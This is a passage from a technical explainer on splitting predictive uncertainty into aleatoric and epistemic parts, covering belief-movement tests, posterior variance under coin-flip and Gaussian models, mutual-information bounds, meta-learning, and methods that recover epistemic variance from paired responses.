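Vₙ = E[(μₙ₊₁ − μₙ)² + … + (μ_N − μ_N₋₁)² | D] + E[V_N | D]

In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the running average of the items converges to m(θ), so the leftover term E[V_N | D] goes to zero as N grows. The current epistemic variance then equals the expected sum of the squares of all future changes in the forecast.

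For an unflipped coin from the bag, that sum is 1/12. The first flip moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, a squared change of 1/36, which is a third of the sum. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the forecast moves more slowly. On average, half of the remaining squared change comes within the next 12 flips and nine tenths within the next 108.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove the same identity for a person's changing belief about an event in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in turn and an observer tracks the probability that both land heads. The belief starts at 1/4, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin shows tails, the belief drops to 0 and the sum of squared changes is 1/16. If it shows heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a sum of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average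 sum is 3/16, which equals the starting variance.

The identity must use squared changes in belief. If a belief moves in enough tiny steps, the sum of its absolute changes can exceed any limit while the sum of their squares stays small.

A Bayesian's movement must match the fall in uncertainty on average, so the identity can also be used to test whether forecasts could be Bayesian. The tester doesn't need to know what process generates the data, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices on a betting exchange moved by about the right amount after the researchers removed high-frequency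 noise.

The test needs the variance as well as the forecasts. A Bayesian forecast of a 0-or-1 outcome will almost never jump between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times, but Augenblick and Rabin show that such jumping can be the most likely result when the outcome could turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion.

Five language models, including GPT-5.4, failed a version of the test in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The models chose successive batches of experiments in chemistry and protein design. Another language model used their written reasoning to estimate the probability they assigned to each ingredient belonging to the best recipe. In all the settings tested, these probabilities moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted, and the excess was largest when the first results came in.

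Errors in measuring beliefs could produce the same pattern. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that independent random errors of variance σ² in the recorded beliefs add 2σ² to the expected movement at each step, with no matching fall in uncertainty. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found excess movement. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and these correlated fairly well (0.76) with the beliefs taken from the reasoning. For predictors like these, the sum of squared changes in belief would overstate how much they had learned, which is a problem for estimators that use past changes to measure epistemic variance.

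### When an observation raises the epistemic variance

The guarantee covers only the average over possible observations, so a tail after seven heads in a row could raise the epistemic variance. Suppose instead that a coin from the bag has come up tails eight times in a row. The posterior is Beta(1, 9), the forecast for heads is 10%, and the epistemic variance is 0.0082. A ninth tail lowers it to 0.0069, but a head raises it to 0.0124. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.0074, which is still below 0.0082.

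Comparing the variance of a Beta(a, b) posterior before and after a head shows that the head raises the variance exactly when the forecast for heads is below s / (3s + 2), where s = a + b. This threshold is always less than one third. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the practical half of this rule, which is that a head lowers the variance if the odds against heads are no longer than 2 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the threshold for a tail is 0.316 and the forecast for a tail is 0.333, so a tail barely lowers the variance.

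In a comment on Cook's post, a reader attributes the rise to the shape of the posterior. Beta(1, 9) has most of its mass near zero and a long tail towards higher biases. Observing a head shifts weight into that tail, where the candidate biases are far apart.

Posterior variance can rise as data accumulate, even in the binomial model. With a uniform prior, the variance is 2/75 after three heads and rises to 2/72 after three more flips that all land tails. This example comes from a comment correcting *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a statistics blog post that lists the binomial model among those in which posterior variance can only decrease. In the post's own example of a rise, a measuring instrument has an unknown amount of noise. One extreme reading suggests that the noise is high, so all the earlier readings count for less.

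When the scale's noise is known, every observation lowers the variance. *BAM* (2022), a paper on Bayesian learning with an adaptive memory, uses the same Gaussian model as an example of this.

The distinction matters for methods that rely on the variance falling. *Covariance-Informed Subspace* (2026) speeds up Bayesian inference by concentrating on directions in parameter space in which data shrink the variance. With a linear model and Gaussian noise, the variance never rises in any direction, but in more complex models this holds only on average over the possible observations. In the Beta model of the coin, a + b, the number of flips plus the weight of the prior, does grow with every flip. Cook's *Posterior variance* (2026) calls this sum the precision.

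### How fast it falls

For the coin, a head moves the forecast p up by (1 − p)/(s + 1) and a tail moves it down by p/(s + 1). The average squared change is p(1 − p)/(s + 1)², while the epistemic variance is p(1 − p)/(s + 1). So each flip removes, on average, a fraction 1/(s + 1) of the epistemic variance. The uniform prior has s = 2, and multiplying the surviving fractions gives

E[Vₙ] = 1/12 × (2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n + 1)/(n + 2)) = 1 / (6(n + 2))

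For a large number of flips n, the epistemic variance falls like 1/n. The corresponding standard deviation falls like 1/√n, so halving the typical error in the estimated bias takes about four times as many flips.

The epistemic variance of the Gaussian mean is 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²), so it shrinks at the same rate. The prior matters only early on. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 4, the variance after ten readings is 0.098, and with a prior a hundred times wider it would be 0.100.

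The epistemic variance shrinks much faster if θ can take only a few well-separated values. When the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, the expected epistemic variance after n flips is at most 0.09 × 0.8ⁿ, because each flip multiplies the odds in favour of one of the two biases by 4.

| Observations | Coin from the bag (average) | Coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 (average) | Gaussian mean, σ² = 1, τ² = 4 |
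|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.0556 | 0.0576 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 0.0046 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 |

### The cumulative cost of not knowing θ

Log loss makes it possible to add up the epistemic part over a whole sequence. The chain rule for mutual information splits what n items reveal about θ into what each one adds:

I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(θ; Y₁) + I(θ; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(θ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

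Each term on the right is the epistemic part of one forecast, averaged over the contexts that might precede it. The sum is therefore the total extra log loss that a Bayes-optimal predictor incurs because θ is unknown.

Xu and Raginsky use known results on how this sum grows. If θ has d continuous components, lies in a bounded region and affects the data smoothly, then for large n the sum is close to

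(d/2) log n + a constant that depends on the prior and the model

The smoothness conditions also require different values of θ to give different distributions, since data can't distinguish values that give the same one. For the coin from the bag, the sum is 1.23 bits after 10 flips, 2.74 after 100 and 4.38 after 1,000. The aleatoric part of the log loss over those 1,000 flips is about 721 bits, so ignorance of the bias accounts for about 0.6% of the total.

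A sum that grows like (d/2) log n must have terms that shrink like d/(2n), in nats. Xu and Raginsky bound the next term without the smoothness conditions. For independent draws given θ, no term in the sum exceeds the one before it, because extra context can only reduce what remains to learn. The epistemic part after n items is therefore at most the average of the first n terms, I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ)/n. For the coin after ten flips, this bound is 0.123 bits, while the epistemic part itself averages 0.056 bits.

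The mutual information also gives bounds for other losses. For bounded outcomes, the earlier bound implies that the epistemic variance is also at most of order d/n. For zero-one loss, the excess error rate is at most the square root of half the mutual information, so it is at most of order √(d/n).

The square-root bound can be far too loose. For the coin from the bag, the expected excess of wrong calls after an even number of flips is exactly 1/(4(n + 1)). After ten flips that is 0.023, while the bound is 0.139. The predictor is likely to miscall only coins whose bias is within about 1/√n of one half. About 1/√n of the coins in the bag are that close to fair, and miscalling one raises the chance of a wrong call by only about 1/√n, so the expected excess is of order 1/n. Xu and Raginsky also prove a d/n rate for noiseless yes-or-no outcomes, where the input and θ together determine the answer.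 Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way.

All these results assume a correct model and an exact posterior. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, drop the second assumption. Take any collection of models, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule, and average their predictions. Under squared loss,

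average error of the models = error of the averaged prediction + variance among the models

If the true mean function is among the candidates, the variance among the models can't exceed their average excess error. So proving that the models' average error approaches the noise level, at a rate between roughly 1/√n and 1/n up to a logarithmic factor, also proves that the variance vanishes. But an approximate posterior can lose its variance while the averaged prediction is still wrong. Futami and colleagues connect this with the common finding that the variance among models understates epistemic uncertainty.

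### Learning the family and learning the task

So far the prior has been fixed. A predictor may also have to learn the prior from related sequences, as when someone who doesn't know what kind of coins a bag contains flips several of them before drawing the one that matters. Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, add a second latent variable U, which describes the family of tasks and fixes the prior for θ. The predictor has seen N earlier tasks with m observations each and now has m observations from a new task. Under log loss,

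epistemic part ≤ I(U; earlier tasks) / (Nm) + I(θ; present data | U) / m

The family term is of order d log N / N when m is fixed, and the term for the present task is of order d log m / m. More tasks shrink only the family term, so some epistemic uncertainty remains if the predictor has too little data from the present task.

The weighing example shows both effects exactly. Suppose the weights of a factory's objects vary around the factory average with variance 1, and the prior for that average has variance 3. A new object's weight then has prior variance 4, as in the earlier table, and each reading again has noise variance 1.

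| Readings of the new object | No other objects weighed | Ten others weighed once each | Factory average known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.091 |

Weighing ten other objects removes most of the uncertainty about the factory, but the variance can't fall below 1 until someone weighs the new object. After ten readings of the new object, the other objects hardly matter.

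Jose and colleagues found the same pattern with small neural networks whose weights varied from task to task around a common centre. When this variation was small (variance 0.01), earlier tasks reduced the epistemic uncertainty about a new one, but the benefit levelled off. More observations from the new task brought the uncertainty towards zero. When the variance was 1, the earlier tasks barely helped. The mutual information figures came from neural estimators and the bounds were numerically loose, so the shape of the curves is more reliable than their exact heights.

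For a meta-trained predictor, the training sequences correspond to the earlier tasks and the context corresponds to the present data. Longer training can bring the network closer to the right prior for coins from the bag, but it can't reveal the bias of a coin the network hasn't seen yet.

### Sources that change

The proof that epistemic variance falls on average also assumes that θ stays the same. If the source changes to a new θ, much of what the predictor learned about the old one stops being useful.

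Suppose that before each flip there is a 1% chance that someone swaps the coin for a fresh one from the bag. Even a predictor that knew the last coin's bias to be 0.9 would be unsure about the bias behind the next flip, with variance

0.01 × 1/12 + 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.0024

If the coin never changes, the epistemic part falls to that level on average after 67 flips and then keeps shrinking. With the swaps, no record of past flips can remove the epistemic part that remains.

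Gradual change also keeps the epistemic variance from shrinking to zero. If the object on the scale gains or loses a little weight before each reading, with variance 0.01, and the readings have noise variance 1, the epistemic variance settles at about 0.105. If the weight were constant, the epistemic variance would reach that value after nine or ten readings.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether networks learn to handle abrupt changes. Each sequence had 256 coin flips divided into segments, with a new bias for each segment and no signal when one ended. In the main version, the bias had an even chance of switching at the midpoint, then an even chance in the middle of each half, and so on. An exact Bayesian algorithm for this source averages over the possible switch positions and keeps counts of heads and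 tails for every possible segment.

The experiment tracked regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that is always given the current bias. Averaged over sequences, regret is the part of the log loss due to epistemic uncertainty. In the published example sequence, the regret of both the exact algorithm and a trained LSTM jumped after a switch and fell again as flips from the new segment came in. After a switch, the predictor has to infer both that the coin has changed and what the new bias is.

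A comparison predictor received the switching times and reset its counts at each one, so its regret came only from not knowing the new bias. When the switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the timing and matched this predictor. When the timing was random, they came close to the exact Bayesian algorithm. With the best of ten random initialisations, every architecture was near-optimal except a plain recurrent network, which did slightly worse on the main source.

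The networks learned solutions specific to the switching pattern in their training data. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on segments with uniformly random lengths, networks trained on a different switching pattern lost accuracy, much as the exact algorithm for that pattern did. Performance also declined on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, sixteen times the training length, though it declined least for the LSTMs.

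## What "reducible" and "irreducible" depend on

Many definitions describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain. The law of total variance splits the variance into the part that knowing θ would explain and the rest, whether or not more data would reveal θ. For repeated flips of one coin, the two descriptions agree because enough flips reveal the bias. They differ when the available data carry no information about the part of θ that matters for the forecast.

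### A hidden bit that the data never reveal

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which inputs fall into two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. The predictor must predict a label in region 1, where every label equals a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The forecast is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Anyone who knew J could forecast the label perfectly, so the aleatoric variance is zero and all 0.25 is epistemic. Labels from region 0 have the same probabilities whatever J is, so ten million of them would leave the forecast at 50%. A single label from region 1 would reveal J and remove all the variance.

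This agrees with the earlier result that an observation lowers the epistemic variance by the expected squared change in the forecast. Here the forecast never changes, so the epistemic variance never falls.

In a noisy version, labels in region 1 match J only 90% of the time. The aleatoric variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Knowing J would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, so the epistemic variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Data from region 0 still have no effect on either part. One label from region 1 reduces the epistemic part to 0.058 on average, two reduce it to 0.035, and five to 0.005. Young's bounds on how well such labels separate the two values of J imply that the epistemic part is at most 0.16 × 0.6ᵏ on average after k labels.

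If a small share of the training data comes from region 1, the epistemic variance goes to zero slowly. With noiseless labels and one observation in a thousand from region 1, it takes 693 observations to halve the expected epistemic variance. With one in a million, it takes about 693,000. When training data is limited, a very small share therefore reduces the variance little more than none would.

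### Young's three-way split

Young uses the construction to prove that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the common way of measuring it. Kendall and Gal (2017) defined it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". If "data" means more training data, the uncertainty about the label in region 1 isn't epistemic by that definition. But the usual measure, the mutual information between the latent variable and the next item, counts all of it as epistemic, and so does the variance split.

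Young therefore proposes three categories:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain if θ were known
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove

Suppose we want to forecast the total number of heads when two coins from the bag are each flipped once. One has shown 7 heads in 10 flips and the other has never been flipped. We can keep flipping the first coin but have no access to the second until the forecast is due. The total variance is 0.4722, of which 0.3718 is aleatoric. The first coin contributes 0.0171 of sample-reducible variance, and the second contributes 0.0833 of mechanism-reducible variance. Reporting only the sum of these two contributions, 0.1004, as epistemic variance would overstate by a factor of about six how much variance further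 flips of the first coin could remove.

One objection is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but replies that working systems rely on the narrower meaning. Some systems collect more of the same data wherever epistemic uncertainty is high, and some researchers validate an estimator by showing that its output shrinks as the data set grows. An estimator that correctly reported 0.25 in region 1 would fail that validation.

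Young acknowledges that the underlying idea isn't new. Haußmann and colleagues, for example, count a shift between training and test conditions as a source of epistemic uncertainty that more data from the original conditions won't remove. Young adds a proof and an example in which every quantity can be calculated.

Calibration checks don't detect the problem either, because across many tasks of this kind, half the labels in region 1 are 1, as a 50% forecast implies.

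### When data raise the epistemic part

Data can even increase the epistemic part. In another of Young's examples, J and the target label Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows only whether they differ. The forecast for Y is 50% both before and after the sensor reading, so the variance stays at 0.25. Before the reading, the variance is all aleatoric, because knowing J wouldn't help forecast Y. Afterward it is all epistemic, because knowing J would give Y exactly.

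Young found a similar effect in an experiment with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves in which nearby points have correlated heights. The predictor received noisy readings of a curve at inputs between −3 and 3 and had to forecast a reading at 4. The hidden bit J did not affect the curve between −3 and 3, but at 4 it determined whether the height was multiplied by 1 or 1.25. Averaged over 20,000 simulated contexts, the mutual information between J and the target rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 readings to 0.01446 with 32. It stayed at 0.1155 for a target at 8, which was too far away for the readings to be informative.

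The increase occurs because readings near 3 indicate whether the curve is high or low at 4. Without them, the mean forecast is zero for both values of J. Once the curve appears to be high, J affects how high the forecast should be.

This is consistent with the proof that epistemic variance falls on average, because that proof requires the target to be independent of the data given θ. The mean given θ then stays fixed while the predictor learns about θ. Here the readings and the target depend on the same curve, and J alone doesn't determine the curve. Young's definition of a prediction problem includes the independence requirement, which the Gaussian process violates when J is the only latent variable. If the requirement held and the data carried no information about J, the epistemic part would stay constant.

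Including the curve in θ restores the independence, and the epistemic part then falls. The table shows how much one reading at 3 changes the variance of the target at 4 on average, using Young's settings.

| Latent variable θ | | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J alone | Before the reading | 1.321 | 0 | 1.321 |
| J alone | After the reading | 0.868 | 0.006 | 0.874 |
| J and the curve | Before the reading | 0.040 | 1.281 | 1.321 |
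| J and the curve | After the reading | 0.040 | 0.834 | 0.874 |

The total variance falls by the same amount in both cases. If θ is J alone, the aleatoric term falls as the predictor learns about the curve, even though that term is supposed to be irreducible.

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces the epistemic part, measured as mutual information and averaged over possible data:

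reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z still gives about J once the target Y is known. In the sensor example, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, so the reading raises the epistemic part by one bit. The formula also shows why choosing observations only for their information about J can waste effort, since some of that information may be irrelevant to the target.

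### Which variable counts as θ

The same choice arises in any model with several layers of unknowns. Suppose a shop is forecasting tomorrow's sales. The daily number of visitors N varies around an unknown long-run average λ, and each visitor buys one item with probability ½. The shop's past sales give a posterior for λ with mean 10 and variance 2.

Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, work out the variance for this type of model, in which N has a Poisson distribution given λ and λ has a gamma distribution. With p as the probability of buying, the variance has three sources:

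- visitors' decisions whether to buy: p(1 − p) E[λ] = 2.5
- daily variation in the number of visitors: p² E[λ] = 2.5
- uncertainty about the long-run average: p² Var(λ) = 0.5

If θ is λ, the aleatoric variance is 5.0 and the epistemic variance is 0.5. If θ is tomorrow's N, the aleatoric variance is 2.5 and the epistemic variance is 3.0. Both splits are valid and add up to 5.5. More sales records would shrink only the 0.5, whereas knowing the day's visitor count before forecasting its sales would remove the whole 3.0.

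The order of conditioning also matters. Conditioning on λ and then on N gives three terms. Conditioning on N first gives only two, because sales depend on λ only through N, and λ therefore accounts for no further variance once N is known. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, takes its title from the fact that the total variance stays the same however it is divided.

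Adding a variable to θ can only move variance from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part. This follows from applying the law of total variance again to the aleatoric term. The variance is all aleatoric if θ is a constant and all epistemic if θ includes the next item.

In the running example, suppose the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 flips was equally likely, before the flips, to be a fair coin or a coin from the bag. The posterior probability that it is fair is 0.563, the forecast for heads is 0.573 and the total variance is 0.2447. If θ is only the type of coin, the epistemic variance is 0.0068. If θ also includes the coin's bias, it is 0.0143.

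### Adding an input

Giving the predictor a new input also moves variance out of the aleatoric part. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random before each flip, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. If the predictor sees only the results, each flip has a variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric.

Suppose one coin is red and the other blue, and the predictor sees the colour before each flip. If it knows which colour has which bias, the variance falls to 0.16. If it doesn't, the variance of the first flip is still 0.25, but 0.09 of that is now epistemic, and further flips with visible colours will remove that part.

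Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a similar example in which two overlapping classes become separable once the predictor receives a second feature. They expect extra features to generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. *JUCAL* (2026) also describes measuring additional features as a practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which more observations of the same kind can't reduce.

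The reduction holds only on average. Suppose each flip uses a two-headed coin with probability 80% and a fair coin with probability 20%. The chance of heads is 90% and the variance is 0.09. Seeing which coin is in use lowers the variance to zero when the coin is two-headed but raises it to 0.25 when the coin is fair, for an average of 0.05.

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, illustrate the extremes of this argument with a die. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, under the true relationship between them. All the uncertainty about a fair die is aleatoric if the inputs contain nothing about the throw, but none is if they include every relevant physical quantity, because the throw is then deterministic.

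Quantum physics may limit how much randomness can be removed by adding variables. Haußmann and colleagues point out that in standard quantum mechanics no additional variable would make radioactive decay predictable. They therefore distinguish randomness that is irreducible by physical law from randomness that is irreducible only within a chosen model. The variance formula treats both the same way.

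### The boundary as a modelling choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded from cases like these that the two categories are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". The same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. They still recommended making the distinction, because it shows engineers which uncertainties they could reduce.

Li and colleagues give the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers treat the wind as random, but they estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so those statistics are also uncertain. An engineer who forecasts next year's strongest gust faces both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and could make part of the aleatory variance epistemic by adding a climate variable to the model.

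The choice of model also affects whether errors caused by the model itself count as reducible. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the resulting errors are irreducible as long as the model must be a straight line, but reducible if it can be a curve. *Position* (2025) notes that some definitions would therefore count these errors as aleatoric and others as epistemic.

What researchers could adjust has also influenced the usual classification. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that earlier machine-learning research usually worked with a fixed data set, so researchers could adjust only the model's parameters and came to identify epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about those parameters. A system that can ask its user to clarify a question has another way to reduce uncertainty.

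### Two labels for several quantities

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the two terms are used for too many different quantities. They trace several competing definitions to the papers that popularized the terms in deep learning. They express these definitions in terms of entropy, but the same problem arises with variance.

Suppose the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 flips came from the bag and has a true bias of 0.6. "Aleatoric variance" could then refer to any of these:

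- the posterior average of the variance given the bias, 0.205
- the variance of the flips that produced the context, 0.24
- the variance of the flips used to test the predictor, which is 0.09 if the testers switch to a coin with bias 0.9
- the variance of the forecast after unlimited data

For the coin from the bag, the last of these is also 0.24, because the forecast converges to the true bias. A predictor that allowed only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 would instead converge to 0.8, with a variance of 0.16.

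"Epistemic" also has several meanings. It can refer to uncertainty about the parameters, which may have no effect on the forecast, as with an unknown slope when the input is zero. It can also refer to the posterior variance of the mean, here 0.017, or to the amount by which the total variance will fall with unlimited data. For this coin the total will rise from 0.222 to 0.24, so the reduction is −0.018. The 0.017 is the average reduction over the predictor's posterior, and the reduction for a particular coin can differ from it.

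Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. The user specifies a loss function, which defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The user also specifies how the predictor learns from data and how it will collect more. The split is then

reducible part = present uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

and the irreducible part is the expected uncertainty that remains. This definition doesn't need a latent parameter or a Bayesian learner. It also makes the data source explicit, as Young's split does. In the noiseless two-region example with squared loss, the 0.25 is irreducible if the plan is to sample only region 0 and reducible if the plan includes region 1. The plan stops mattering in the limit if the model is correct, the updates are exactly Bayesian and the samples eventually cover all the inputs densely.

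Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction expected from a realistic number of observations. After 7 heads in 10 flips of the coin from the bag, the predictor's estimate is that one more flip will remove only 0.0013 of the 0.0171 on average. This estimate must use the model's own simulations of future data, so the model's errors affect it too.

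Their experiments suggest why mutual information can still be useful. In simple models with exact posteriors, mutual information was closer to the average information the next real observation would provide about the parameters than to the eventual fall in predictive entropy. Total predictive entropy was a better estimate of that eventual fall, but mutual information worked better in tests of active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label. The short-run gain is what matters there, because the model chooses only a few examples at a time.

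### Stating the model, the inputs and the data source

These arguments don't make the split arbitrary, because the law of total variance gives exactly one answer once θ, the inputs and the context are fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the split as depending on the inputs, the possible outputs, the set of candidate models and the distribution of the data. Young's example shows that a user who wants to know how much of the epistemic part is removable must also specify where new data will come from.

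For an exchangeable sequence, the predictor's forecasts determine which θ is relevant. In the shop example, sales on two future days are linked only through λ, so their covariance is 0.5. This equals the epistemic variance when θ is λ, not the 3.0 when θ is tomorrow's number of visitors. In the example with two types of coin, the covariance of the next two flips is 0.0143, so the relevant θ includes the bias as well as the type.

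Covariances can also show which data would reduce epistemic variance. In the noisy two-region example, two labels from region 1 have a covariance of 0.16, the full epistemic variance. A label from region 0 and a label from region 1 have zero covariance. For binary labels, zero covariance means independence, so observing a label from region 0 doesn't help predict one from region 1.

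## Recovering the split from pairs and simulated continuations

Many different posteriors can lead to the same forecast, so estimating a trained predictor's epistemic variance takes more than one forecast.

### Why one forecast is not enough

If the predicted probability of heads is p, the total variance of the next flip is p(1 − p), whatever posterior produced p. For p = 2/3, it is 0.2222. This variance is all aleatoric if the posterior has narrowed to a bias of exactly 2/3, and all epistemic if the coin has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3. Other posteriors with the same mean can give any split in between. Samples of a single next flip therefore can't identify the distribution over the bias, but longer simulated sequences can, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

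Forecasts of numerical outcomes are more detailed but still ambiguous. After three readings, the scale from the earlier example had noise variance 4 and epistemic variance 1, so its forecast was a Gaussian with variance 5. A more precise scale with noise variance 1 and epistemic variance 4 gives the same forecast.

Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which the outcome is a weighted sum of two inputs with unknown weights. The only observation has inputs (1, 1) and outcome 1, which suggests that the weights add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single hump centred on its mean, (0.5, 0.5). Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, which makes it likely that some weights are zero, the posterior has the same mean but two clusters, because either weight alone could account for the outcome.

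The mean prediction for any input depends only on the mean weights, so the two posteriors agree on every mean prediction. For the inputs (1, −1), both forecasts have mean 0, but one has a single peak and the other has two. Several earlier studies compared transformers with Bayesian predictors by their mean predictions, which can't distinguish these posteriors. Comparing the full forecasts would distinguish them here, but it wouldn't help with a coin, because the mean determines the whole forecast.

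### Predicting two outcomes at once

A joint forecast for two flips distinguishes the posteriors, because the covariance of the flips equals the epistemic variance, as derived earlier. In the table, the epistemic variance is the chance of two heads minus 0.444, which is (2/3)².

| Posterior over the bias | Heads | Two heads | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |
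| After 7 heads in 10 flips | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.017 |
| After 1 head in 1 flip | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

A meta-trained coin predictor can learn these joint probabilities because its training sequences contain many flips of each coin, but an ordinary image classifier can't, because its training set usually has one label per image. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts, for each X-ray in a large group, a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show a need for a cast and the other half clearly show no need. If each scan has one label, half the labels are yes in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

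Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They collect two independent responses to each input and train a network to predict both with the usual log loss. The network can see the first response when it forecasts the second, which they call cheating. Seeing it doesn't help if the network's forecast already equals the true probabilities for that input. It does help if the network gives the same forecast for inputs with different true probabilities, because the first response is evidence about which kind of input this is.

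Their guarantee requires the pair forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that among inputs with the same pair forecast, each pair of responses occurs as often as predicted. The covariance V for a response then equals the average squared gap between its predicted and true probabilities over those inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, for any β between 0 and 1, the gap is smaller than √(V/β) for at least a fraction 1 − β of those inputs.

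These intervals are wide because they have to hold for a distribution of any shape. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, V is 0.0171 and the 95% interval is 2/3 ± 0.58, while the exact posterior puts 95% of its probability between 0.39 and 0.89. An interval of ±0.1 requires a V of 0.0005 or less. The guarantee also applies to the group of inputs as a whole, so the interval may be wrong for a particular input.

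For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues don't need the network to be calibrated if they can test it on further pairs of responses. If the forecast is p and the two responses are y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages to the squared difference between p and the true probability, because the noise in the two responses is independent. Comparing these products with the predicted variances shows how much to enlarge the variances. The resulting intervals are valid even for a badly trained network. An earlier result shows that useful intervals of this kind are impossible with only one response per input, unless one makes assumptions about the data.

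Johnson and colleagues tested the method on photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled. Their best pair-trained network predicted an epistemic variance of 0.054, summed over the ten labels, and its squared error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks had nearly the same error, 0.053, but predicted only 0.014. On a harder version with scrambled images, the pair-trained network predicted 0.153 and had an error of 0.150, while the ensemble still predicted 0.014 and had an error of 0.148. Both were 94.9% accurate on the original photographs, so training on pairs did not reduce accuracy there.

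The method also works for text, where a true sentence can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability of each generated statement by its probability after the network had seen the same statement as a first response. A ratio near 1 means the low probability comes from the variety of phrasings. For a calibrated network, the share of statements that the true source would never produce is at most 1 minus the average ratio.

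The share of false statements was usually slightly below this bound. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated network, and in rare cases they reached about 10,000. Miscalibration also sometimes made the image networks produce negative variances, so the researchers added a training penalty to discourage them.

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the method from two responses per input to any number k. With k responses, a calibrated model can recover the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities. The variance split needs only the first two moments, so two responses are enough. The estimated aleatoric part then equals the true noise averaged over all inputs with the same prediction, with no assumptions about the data. Recovering the whole distribution takes more responses, and the error shrinks only like 1/√k. Their procedure for adjusting an existing model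 also needs a number of examples that grows like the number of labels to the power k. With ten labels, going from two responses to five requires 1,000 times as many examples.

Repeated responses are easy to get when people label images or when a large model labels training data for a smaller one, but impossible to get for many medical outcomes, which happen only once per patient. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the problem, since single outcomes can't distinguish the two groups of X-rays.

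### Predictive Monte Carlo

Two outcomes reveal the epistemic variance, but the rest of the posterior requires longer sequences. Predictive Monte Carlo recovers it by letting the predictor continue the sequence itself. Fortini and Petrone introduced the method in 2020, and Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023) developed a more general version in *Martingale posterior distributions*. For the coin, it works as follows:

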